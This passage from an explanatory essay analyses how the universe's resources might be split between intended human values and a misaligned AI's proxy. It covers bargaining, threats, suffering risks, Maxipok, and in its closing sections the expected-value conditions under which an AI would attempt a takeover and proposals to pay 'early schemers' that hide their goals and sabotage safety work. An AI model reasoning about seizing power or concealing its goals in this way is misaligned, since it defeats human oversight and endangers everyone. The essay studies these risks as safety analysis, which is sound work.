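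Trade could add value if a single use of resources served both goals, as in the society described earlier that achieves 70% of what is possible for each. But if the best blend achieved only 1% on each view, the two sides would use their galaxies separately. Forethought expects the best uses on linear views to be so specific that a good blend is unlikely.

Trade may add the least between views that look alike. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie or Bob could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods. Trade may likewise add little between an intended goal and a proxy that resembles it. If both need the same kinds of matter and energy but in slightly different arrangements, each side wants the resources that the other wants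 to keep.

Tomasik notes that agents with increasing returns to resources may refuse to compromise, because they prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Two such agents could still avoid a war by agreeing to choose the winner by chance, which Nash's bargaining model allows.

If people with linear views gain so little from trade, most of what they achieve depends on the resources they control beforehand. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists may make up about 10 in N of the people with close to linear preferences, altruistic or not. Altruists would be overrepresented because few people today have values on a cosmic scale. But great wealth and long reflection could lead many others to develop linear preferences of their own.

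### A thousand times as much

Eric Drexler is more hopeful about rivals for the same resources. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes greed less attractive. Suppose two sides each hold half a unit of resources, and advanced AI could increase the total from 1 unit to 1,000. An even split would give each side 500 units, and a successful grab for 90% would give one side 900. With logarithmic utility, each side starts at ln 0.5, or about −0.7. The even split would raise that to ln 500, or about 6.2, and the grab would raise it to ln 900, or about 6.8. The even split therefore provides 92% of the gain that the grab would.

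The difference between ln 900 and ln 500 is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, the same as the gap between 90% and 50% of the original unit. But a side now has more to lose from a failed grab. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which a grab is still worth trying, assuming failure leaves a side with its original half unit and none of the growth.

| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
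|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 times | 4% | 44% |

Growth makes the grab a bad gamble for a side with logarithmic utility unless success is almost certain. But the risk that a side with linear utility would accept never falls below 44%, because 900 units are still worth 1.8 times as much to it as 500. Drexler's argument is therefore little reassurance about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

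Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that ordinary logarithmic utility doesn't fully support his claim. Such a utility function values an increase from $100,000 a year to $200,000 the same as one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care much more about the first. He concludes that people judge a huge windfall from their current position, and that his argument requires them to face the expansion as a single decision. If they face it as a series of small steps, each step could bring back the incentive to fight over shares. He also accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem however abundant resources are.

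Growth may make unequal shares easier to accept too. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, imagines that Alice has two units of resources, Bob has one, and both holdings double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each level of wealth only a year after she does. This is comforting only while growth continues. Once they are using every reachable galaxy, Alice permanently has two-thirds of the total, and someone with a linear view would care about that far more than about the year's delay.

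### Bargaining before and after people are rich

Forethought argues that Nash bargaining today could give a very different result from the same bargaining among people who are already very rich. The difference comes from quasilinear preferences, in which personal wants can be fully satisfied but other wants can't.

Suppose a group gets 9 points from comfortable lives, which take a negligible share of the universe, and up to 1 more point from cosmic projects, in proportion to the share y it gets for them. The other side's value is proportional to its own share, 1 − y. If the group would have nothing without a deal, Nash's rule maximizes (9 + y)(1 − y), which is largest at y = 0. The group gets its comfortable lives but nothing for its cosmic projects, and the other side gets almost all of the universe.

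Now suppose the group is already comfortable and will stay so whatever happens. Its disagreement point rises from 0 to 9, and the product becomes y(1 − y), so it gets half the universe. Its preferences are the same as before, but it no longer needs the deal to get the things that mattered most to it.

For someone with a linear view, whether waiting is better depends on which side is pursuing the intended goal. If the group's cosmic projects are the intended goal, that person should want the group to become secure before it bargains, because in an early bargain it would give up those projects for comfort. If the linear side is pursuing the intended goal, an early bargain is better because the group still has urgent needs that the linear side can meet.

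### Deals that depend on not knowing

Another reason to bargain early is that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. *Law-Following AI 3* suggested that two leading nations might agree to share AGI's economic benefits instead of racing to build it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calculates the gains from such a deal. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000.

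The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power receives just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the race. The last column applies Nash's rule to the same figures.

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Weaker power's units under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | about 1,150 |
| 95% | 3,688 | about 620 |
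| 99% | 879 | about 150 |

Delay reduces the expected surplus. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will make one power or the other a 90% favorite, waiting reduces the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever power the news favors. A power that expects to grow stronger has no special reason to wait, because a correct estimate of its chances already includes that growth. The favorite may still want to hold out for better terms, but Forethought argues that the weaker power can offer it enough to settle now.

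Almost all of this surplus comes from the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If both powers had linear utility, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than an even split. They would have no reason to make a deal unless the race itself was destructive. A government that fears losing everything probably has roughly logarithmic utility, but an AI with a linear proxy might not.

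A side with linear utility can still gain by insuring a more cautious one. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Each will have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob promises Annie 30 units if it booms, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises her average from 55 units to 66 and lowers his from 55 to 44, but he prefers it because his worst outcome improves from 10 units to 18. Someone with a linear moral view could use deals like this to gain more resources on average from people who mainly want security.

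People could also make trades that depend on what they later discover about morality. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben cares equally about resources either way, and each of them has 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory proves true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it proves false. The number of units Ben can expect rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, and the expected good by Ava's standard nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. With many trading partners she could gain more, but never more than tenfold. The limit is one divided by the theory's probability, so it doesn't depend on how much good resources would do if the theory is true.

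An obvious objection is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood them. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The paper suggests testing whether people understand a deal, letting a later authority cancel badly judged deals, and perhaps allowing nobody to stake more than 10% of their future claims. The cap would limit the damage from mistakes while still allowing some trade.

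Forethought and finm (2026) summarized the paper in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, and several readers doubted the proposed terms. One suggested that the parties agree only on general principles and let wiser people or AIs work out the exchange later. This would protect the parties from some early mistakes, but they would have to trust whoever interpreted the principles after one side had become much stronger. Another reader thought if the two powers could cooperate this well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

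### Keeping the bargain

Once one side is sure it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal. Ord points out that consequentialists can be especially difficult partners, because under most forms of consequentialism they should break their word whenever that leads to better results, provided nobody can punish them and their reputation won't suffer. An AI that cares only about its proxy is a difficult partner for the same reason. An AI with a firm rule against breaking promises would be a better partner, even if its goals were no closer to people's.

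Forethought considers several ways for great powers to enforce a deal. They could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to ignore retaliation. They could jointly build AI systems that enforce the terms, even against their makers. Or they could agree for a limited period, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But a party might secretly build up decisive technology, and a short agreement might lead both sides to race for a stronger position before it expires. Forethought is unsure whether any of these approaches would work, but is more hopeful than not.

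Ord describes another difficulty, which he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and no contract can establish that. People might similarly give an AI resources in exchange for leaving alone a galaxy that it had no plans to use.

Distance makes enforcement even harder. Tomasik calculates that a message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would take 110 million years to reach a central meeting and get an answer back. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The parties could agree on separate regions, or send every probe with the same agreed mixture of goals so that nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. Both plans require AI systems to keep the same goals for billions of years.

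A single AI that served both sides would avoid some of these problems. One reader of Forethought and finm's summary preferred a joint US–Chinese superintelligence to two rival camps because trade within one mind should be easier than trade between two. *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) similarly suggests that if two equally strong groups of people came to give half their concern to each other's values, they would choose roughly the policies they would have bargained for, without needing a contract.

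That equivalence fails for linear goals. An AI that maximized their weighted sum would give everything to whichever goal had slightly more weight, whereas two equally strong sides would have bargained for half each. To get the bargained split from a single AI, its designers would have to make it maximize the product of the two sides' gains instead.

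## Can the proxy's share do harm that outweighs the intended share?

Most of the calculations so far treat the proxy's galaxies as empty. They could contain suffering instead, which would make r negative. This could happen by accident, if the optimizer creates minds that suffer, or on purpose, if one party creates suffering to put pressure on another.

S-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) rates them as comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. But DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, thinks the most extreme s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

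### Near misses

An AI with nearly the right values might create enormous numbers of beings that can feel, because people want a future full of minds. A mistake in its goal would then affect how those beings live. A paperclip maximizer's goal doesn't involve such beings. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls the first case a "near miss" and argues that many such AIs could plausibly cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer.

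In his milder example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because nothing is trying to make them miserable, each galaxy contains far less suffering than it could, but the suffering extends to every galaxy the AI reaches.

His extreme example is an AI meant to maximize V, a perfect description of human values. A sign error makes it maximize −V instead, so it produces the worst universe it can. The result gets worse as the description becomes more complete. For example, if campaigners had persuaded people to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too.

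Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, and developers could guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

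*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a similar point about AI design. A "hyperexistential" catastrophe is one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI with most simple goals would merely kill us, because to do worse it would have to single out what people hate. An AI that represents V completely has the information to do this, and a small change could make it maximize −V. A small change could also make a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 answer −34, but for a calculator, preventing the error is enough. Yudkowsky thinks the worst AI outcomes are bad enough, and rare enough among possible designs, that developers should also keep their designs far away from them.

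Developers could try to guard against a flipped sign with a decoy, by telling the AI that the worst possible event is for someone to write a particular meaningless code on paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would then fill the universe with paper. But Yudkowsky expects an AI to see that no one would have a reason to write the code if the AI didn't care about it, and so to build successors without the decoy. He prefers an early AI that performs limited tasks and has no description of what people consider worse than death. A commenter objected that such an AI would be indifferent if it ever had to choose between extinction and something worse.

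### Caring about part of what matters

An AI might also understand people well but care about only one aspect of their lives. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* accepts Pope and Turner's idea that training could give an AI several motives, some of them humanlike, but draws a gloomy conclusion. In its example, a superintelligence is motivated to prevent deaths, make diamonds and seek power, and never considers whether people are happy. It might cut off everyone's arms and legs, because people without limbs rarely get into fights or jump off bridges, and they can't interfere with the diamonds.

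The author compares this to people who love a dying parent enough to keep them alive in a miserable institution, but not enough to put the parent's needs ahead of their own work and rest. More generally, the author claims that most things an AI could do to people are bad for them, so an AI that keeps people around without caring how they live will probably make their lives not worth living.

Tomasik gives an example in which concern for animals creates a market for harming them. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters trap birds to meet the demand, sometimes catching the same ones again. He presumes, though, that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes.

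Counting the possible ways to treat people does little to predict which one an AI would choose. Commenters on *Pessimistic Shard Theory* noted that an AI could refuse to let anyone die and still run a universe with more happiness than misery. It could presumably cure diseases and end hunger. Another commenter thought that most of the essay's examples of human care gone wrong came from failing to foresee consequences, a mistake a more intelligent agent would make less often. The author still guessed that there would be more suffering than flourishing.

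The number of victims also matters. If an AI mistreats only the eight billion people alive now, the harm could be confined to one of about 10²² star systems, and on a linear view r would barely change. It becomes strongly negative only if the AI creates suffering minds in many other places.

### Near misses may also contain much that is good

Being close to the intended goal makes happy minds more likely too. Suppose a near miss fills the proxy's galaxies with minds whose happiness and suffering are equally intense, and suffering counts k times as much as happiness on some moral view. Then r is positive if the fraction of happy minds is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1, about 91% when k is 10, and about 99% when k is 100. So two people who give suffering different weights could disagree about whether an empty universe would be better, even if they agree on what the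 AI would build.

The same is true of a small chance of disaster. Suppose a near miss usually gives r a value of 0.1 but has a probability p of producing the worst possible use of the galaxies. If the worst use is as bad as the best use is good, the near miss is better on average than an empty universe when p is below about 9%. If the worst use is 100 times as bad, p must be below about 0.1%.

Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than the alternatives. A near-miss AI might know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would be willing to simulate minds in agony if the calculations were useful. DiGiovanni lists detailed simulations of evolution as one way such suffering could arise, so r might not be 0 even for an alien goal. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a being conscious and create far fewer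 conscious beings than a well-aligned AI would. Tomasik concludes that sign flips and similar errors might be terrible enough to make near misses worse overall even if such errors are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

He also shows why the danger depends on what people ask for. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that minimizes suffering can remove at most that millionth, but a sign flip would make it create nearly all the suffering possible. By this simple calculation, the AI does more harm than good on average if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million. The risk is much smaller for an AI asked to maximize happiness. Happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, so the AI would create a great deal of it if it worked and destroy little if its sign were flipped.

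The intended share might also do harm. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) argue that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make its moral blind spots permanent. Factory farming is an obvious candidate, since people now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for food. If the intended share contained something similar, the proxy's share could be better.

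### Threats

An optimizer that is indifferent to suffering might still create it to put pressure on someone who cares. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Both sides of a voluntary trade can agree that it makes the world no worse, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives her the resources.

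A threat can lower W even if nobody carries it out. Suppose Alice and Bob each control half of all resources. Bob has a linear view and uses his half perfectly, so W is 0.5 by his standards. Alice threatens to spend 1% of all resources on something ten times as bad, per unit, as the best use is good. Carrying out the threat would reduce W by 0.1, so Bob does better to hand over anything less than 10% of all resources. If he gives her 8%, nobody suffers, but W falls to 0.42.

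Alice has less leverage if she threatens to withhold something good. If she were already using 1% of all resources exactly as Bob would, he would give up at most 1% to keep her from stopping. Forethought therefore worries less about threats to withhold or destroy good things than about threats to cause harm. It also suspects that people with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and if so, they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

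If someone carries out threats, the damage depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. Suppose 1% of all resources is used to carry out threats in the worst possible way, and the other 99% goes to the best possible use. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Bads could weigh this much even without an unusual moral view, because some might take far fewer resources to create than the goods that would make up for them.

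Technology that makes agreements reliable could also make threats more credible. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, some groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce what others consider bad unless they are paid. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI built to maximize V gives in to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the worst outcome by human standards.

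Existing laws forbid many threats, especially of violence, and many legal systems recognize that contracts can be signed under duress. But these laws don't cover every threat that could destroy something of value. For example, Bob can lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. Forethought suspects that an objective line is very difficult to draw, and doubts that groups with different values would agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

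MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this subject important but have not studied it closely, and they admit that there is very little public writing on it. Researchers are reluctant to publish because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The 1% in the calculation is an illustration, and there is little public evidence about whether the real figure would be higher or lower.

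### Adding up goods and bads

On a linear view, people can add up all the good in a future and subtract all the bad. Someone with a satiable view also has to decide what levels off. Forethought compares two methods. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that equal amounts cancel on a linear view, and let f be a function that rises toward a limit of 1. If bads have a similar limit, the methods are

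**Separate: V = f(g) − f(b)**

**Joint: V = f(g − b)**

Let one unit be the good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and let f(x) = x/(x + 0.25), so that one such utopia is worth 0.8. When bads outweigh goods, the joint method uses the same curve with a minus sign. Compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. Under the joint method they are worth 0.97 and 0.95, so the first is slightly better. Under the separate method they are worth 0.18 and 0.95, because the unit of bad subtracts 0.8 and the extra good adds almost nothing.

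The table applies both methods to a civilization that has settled all 10²² stars and uses almost all of them well. In the third column, each star system of bads subtracts 0.8, no matter how many such systems there are.

| Star systems used for bads | Separate, with a limit on bads | Separate, with no limit on bads | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.002 | −79 | 1 |
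| A tenth of them all | 0 | −8 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

On the separate method, one bad star system in 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly-great. This holds for any curve on which one good star system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, as long as the method treats goods and bads symmetrically. One equally bad star system then removes more than half of the possible value, and extra good can't make up for it because the goods are already close to their limit. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four-millionths of a cent.

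The AI that cared only about preventing deaths now looks much more dangerous. If it made eight billion people suffer as intensely as the hundred billion citizens of common-sense utopia flourish, the bads would total 0.08 units, and an otherwise perfect universe would lose about a quarter of its value. On a linear view, the loss would be too small to notice.

A defender of the separate method could raise the upper limit so that small harms matter less, but a high enough limit makes the view almost linear again.

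Under the joint method, a future can contain a great deal of harm and still be rated highly, but a small change can alter its value abruptly. In an example from Forethought, galaxies of goods exactly cancel a million galaxies of bads, so the future has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the value to 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "scale tipping" and find it strange that such a small change could turn a worthless future into an excellent one.

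A limit on how bad things can get leads to other strange results. Suppose a world contains 1,000 star systems of suffering and nothing good. Under the separate method with the curve above, adding a million more such systems along with a thousandth of a common-sense utopia would be an improvement. Under the joint method, taking an even chance of adding either the million systems or enough good to cancel the original 1,000 would be an improvement.

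Removing the limit on bads avoids these results, but a joint view may then favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a nearly perfect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the separate method with no meaningful limit on bads is perhaps the least implausible way to limit the value of goods. It fits a view that DiGiovanni describes as common, in which adding a miserable life is equally bad no matter how many already exist, but additional happy lives matter less and less. Someone who holds this view can be satisfied with a tiny intended share, but only if the rest of the universe contains almost no suffering.

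### MacAskill and Moorhouse's verdicts

Forethought combines these considerations to ask whether trade could produce a mostly-great future if only a minority has the right moral view and wants to act on it. The middle column shows the case where people or AIs spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats. On "limited" views, the most value humanity can add is low enough that a small share could come close to reaching it.

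| If the right moral view is | With executed threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, joint, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly-great future likely | Within reach |
| Limited, joint, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Limited, separate, with a limit on bads at least as large as the limit on goods | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most | Within reach |
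| Limited, separate, with no limit on bads or a far larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Within reach |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views can share the same resources | Not reached through trade |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Not reached through trade |

The last column seems too optimistic about the two separate views. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument about one part in 10²² applies to bads from any source, including near misses, useful simulations of suffering minds and neglected animals. Even if people prevented every threat, the future would still fall short if one of these sources produced a few star systems of suffering. The joint views don't have this problem as long as goods greatly outweigh bads.

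For linear views, a future worth 0.4 and one worth a billionth both count as "not reached."

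## What does the possibility of a split change about what to aim for?

Many people who want to improve the long-term future follow a rule that Nick Bostrom named "Maxipok". They try to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An AI that seized control and made nothing of value would cause an existential catastrophe even if it kept some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

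This rule gives no reason to improve an outcome that is already OK. That makes sense if nearly every future is either close to the best or close to worthless, because then only the odds of getting one close to the best matter. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They argue against it partly because different groups may divide the universe's resources.

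### Better odds or a better future

Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the expected value of the future is P·K. MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone wastes the time or money that the action would have taken:

**gain = (P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)**

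The left-hand term is the gain from changing the odds of catastrophe, and the right-hand term is the gain from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that risk to 0. But it would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. If K_b is 1, the gain is

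**(1 − 0.99)·1 + 1·(0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04**

A follower of Maxipok would support the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

This example shows that the rule can give a bad answer, but not how often it does. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing the paper, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Maxipok is a heuristic and can't be true or false. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best. Cotton-Barratt would judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow.

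The same formula applies to a split future. Suppose people have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if they avoid it, would control half of all resources and use them perfectly. On a linear view, P is 0.8 and K is 0.5. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the expected value, while raising K by one point adds 0.008. If each point is equally hard to gain, people should work on whichever is lower. On a satiable view, a larger share adds almost nothing, so avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters.

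### Why a division breaks the assumption

Bostrom defended Dichotomy by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible path over time. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

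One can also defend Dichotomy by claiming that the best use of resources is far better than nearly all others, so a future not aimed at it has almost no value. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this claim, but they point out that Dichotomy could be false even if the claim is true. If some groups put their resources to the best use and others don't, the future's value could be anywhere from about 0 to 100% of the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. A single person could also divide their resources between good and bad uses.

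Such a division might last. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it even against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to cross vast distances and find its targets, while the defender could surround itself with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, a group that had slightly more influence when settlement began could keep slightly more of the universe indefinitely. Helping groups with better values gain that influence would improve the future, even if the loss it prevented was too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

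MacAskill and Assadi point out that, even on satiable views, the value of a split future would vary with how much harm the other groups caused. So a split may not support Dichotomy, even though a small share could be enough to satisfy such views.

MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that futures fall into two clusters or spread evenly between the extremes. Half of their overall forecast is then spread evenly, so the overall forecast lacks the sharp gap that Dichotomy requires. This argument fails if the best futures are, say, a thousand times better on the two-cluster hypothesis, because every future on the other hypothesis would then look close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reply that letting the hypothesis with the highest stakes dominate leads to the runaway expected values described earlier. Their argument from divided resources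 is stronger because it doesn't require comparing stakes between moral views.

### What if there are thousands of groups?

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave the best reply to the argument from divided resources. The commenter accepted the argument if resources are divided among a few large groups, but not if they are divided among a vast number of small ones, because good and bad territories would then average out. Most futures in which people survive long enough to spread out would have a similar total value, so the priority would be to survive until the division.

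Suppose n groups of equal size each have an independent 10% chance of using their territory well. The expected share of well-used resources is 10%, with a standard deviation of √(0.09/n), which is 21 percentage points for two groups but only 0.3 points for 10,000. With 10,000 groups, the share almost always falls between 9% and 11%, so on a linear view the future is worth either about 0 or about 0.1. These are two sharp clusters, as Dichotomy requires, but the upper one is far below the best possible future.

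But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters. If better moral education or better AI advice raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the upper cluster would move to 0.11. With an 80% chance of survival, that would add 0.008 to the expected value, eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Having many groups removes the luck from the outcome, but people can still influence it through anything that affects all the groups at once. The reply is stronger against projects that influence only one group, because turning one of the 10,000 into a certain success would add less than 0.0001.

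The groups' choices may not be independent either. If they all relied on the same few AI systems for advice, they could make the same mistakes, and the total would again vary widely.

Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most permanent, predictable departures from the best path leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could have had, and so count as existential catastrophes. He accepts that an even split of the universe is an exception. On his version, raising the intended share from 5% to 50% would count as preventing a catastrophe, and Maxipok would recommend it. Much of the disagreement about small shares is therefore about which outcomes count as catastrophes and which as disappointing successes. The practical disagreement is greatest when the intended share is already substantial, because someone who follows Maxipok would see little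 reason to raise it from 50% to 60%.

Another commenter observed that Maxipok also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide.

### What an AI would gain from a takeover

A split also changes what an AI has to gain by seizing power. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at F, and the best future it can expect without trying at B. It does better on average by attempting a takeover if its chance of success is greater than

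**(B − F)/(1 − F)**

The table assumes that failure leaves the AI with nothing it values, so F is 0 and the threshold equals B.

| What the AI values | What it expects without a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, linearly | Nothing | Any |
| Resources, linearly | 1% of resources | Above 1% |
| Half its value from a tiny share, half linear in resources | The tiny share | Above 50% |
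| 99% of its value from a tiny share | The tiny share | Above 99% |

Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that can get 99% of what it wants from very few resources. If it expects people to leave it those resources, it has little reason to take a risk. It would be even more cautious if it feared failure. For example, if the AI in the third row considered failure as bad as success is good, F would be −1 and its threshold would rise from 50% to 75%.

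But the last 1% is enough to motivate a takeover if the AI is nearly certain to succeed. With a 99.9% chance of success, the AI in the bottom row expects 0.999 from a takeover and 0.99 without one. It might still hold back if it objected to lying or violence, but Carlsmith points out that an AI with many easy routes to power could probably find one that avoided everything it objected to. He thinks this could apply even to quite virtuous AIs, unless they were also averse to holding that kind of power. Giving AIs a share is therefore most useful while a takeover is still risky for them.

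Value fragility makes the problem worse because, just as people might find an AI's ideal universe worthless, the AI might find theirs worthless. B would then be close to 0, and the AI might gamble on a takeover with a small chance of success. Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might not gamble. The AI might care mainly about the near future, before people had optimized anything to an extreme. It might care about following rules as well as about outcomes. If it needed many other AIs to help it take over, it would have to share the gains with them.

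Carlsmith thinks people could reduce the danger by raising B, whether by coming to care about how things go by the AI's standards or by building institutions that guarantee AIs an acceptable future even if people don't care. He compares this to relations between humans, who also have different values and fear what others would do with absolute power. The guarantee has to be credible, since an AI that doubts it will discount B. Carlsmith doesn't work out how to make it credible or how much people should give up for it.

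### Promising AIs a share

In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research tries to estimate how much people would have to offer. He imagines that they sincerely promise half of all future resources to a single group of AIs with linear values. There might be a 50% chance that people would keep the promise, and the AIs might halve its value again because they couldn't be sure the evidence was real. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of all resources to them, enough to deter a takeover with a 10% chance of success.

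For people with linear values, this is a bad deal. They would give up half the resources half the time, keeping 75% on average, whereas a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success would leave them with 90% on average. For people who need only a small share, the deal could remove a 10% chance of losing everything. If both sides trusted the promise completely, an offer of just over 10% would be enough, so most of what people would give up is due to distrust. Finnveden is hesitant about making such an offer.

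He is more optimistic about AIs that don't share one another's values. Suppose twenty AIs plan a takeover that has a 50% chance of success, after which they would divide the universe equally. Each expects 2.5% of the universe on average, so a credible promise of 3% to the first AI to expose the plot could be enough to break up the group.

AIs with modest wants would take fewer resources to satisfy, but a promise to reward them might make less difference. Finnveden expects that if AIs had helped prevent a takeover, at least one person in a thousand would want to reward them with at least a thousandth of that person's resources. That comes to about a millionth of all resources, which might satisfy the AIs without any formal promise. He guesses that a strong promise could raise the probability that the AIs get this reward by about 10 percentage points.

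Small promises may have the most effect on an AI with mixed wants, such as the one in the third row of the table. Finnveden supposes that an AI's chance of a successful takeover is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Promising a purely linear AI 1% of resources deters it only when its chance of success is below 1%, which reduces the probability of a takeover by 0.005 percentage points. The same promise deters the mixed AI only when its chance is between 50% and 50.5%, but those attempts are far more likely to succeed, so the promise reduces the probability by about 0.25 points, fifty times as much. He adds that the real difference is probably smaller, because an AI's chance of success is more likely to be near 0 or 100% than near the middle.

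Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying AIs that are too weak to take over. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals and works against its developers. An early schemer probably has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control, and its developers will soon replace it with a stronger AI that may not share its goals. Redwood Research suggests that developers donate to a foundation that would represent the early schemer's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal.

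Even two sides that value resources linearly can gain from a deal here, because they face a common rival. Suppose a later AI has a 40% chance of taking everything, and the early AI's help would halve that. If people promise the early AI 5% of whatever they keep, their expected share rises from 60% to 76%, and the early AI's is 4%, compared with less than 1% without the deal. The early AI should accept even if it thinks people are only half as likely to keep the promise as they say. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that schemers with diminishing returns could be bought off with a tiny fraction of all future resources.

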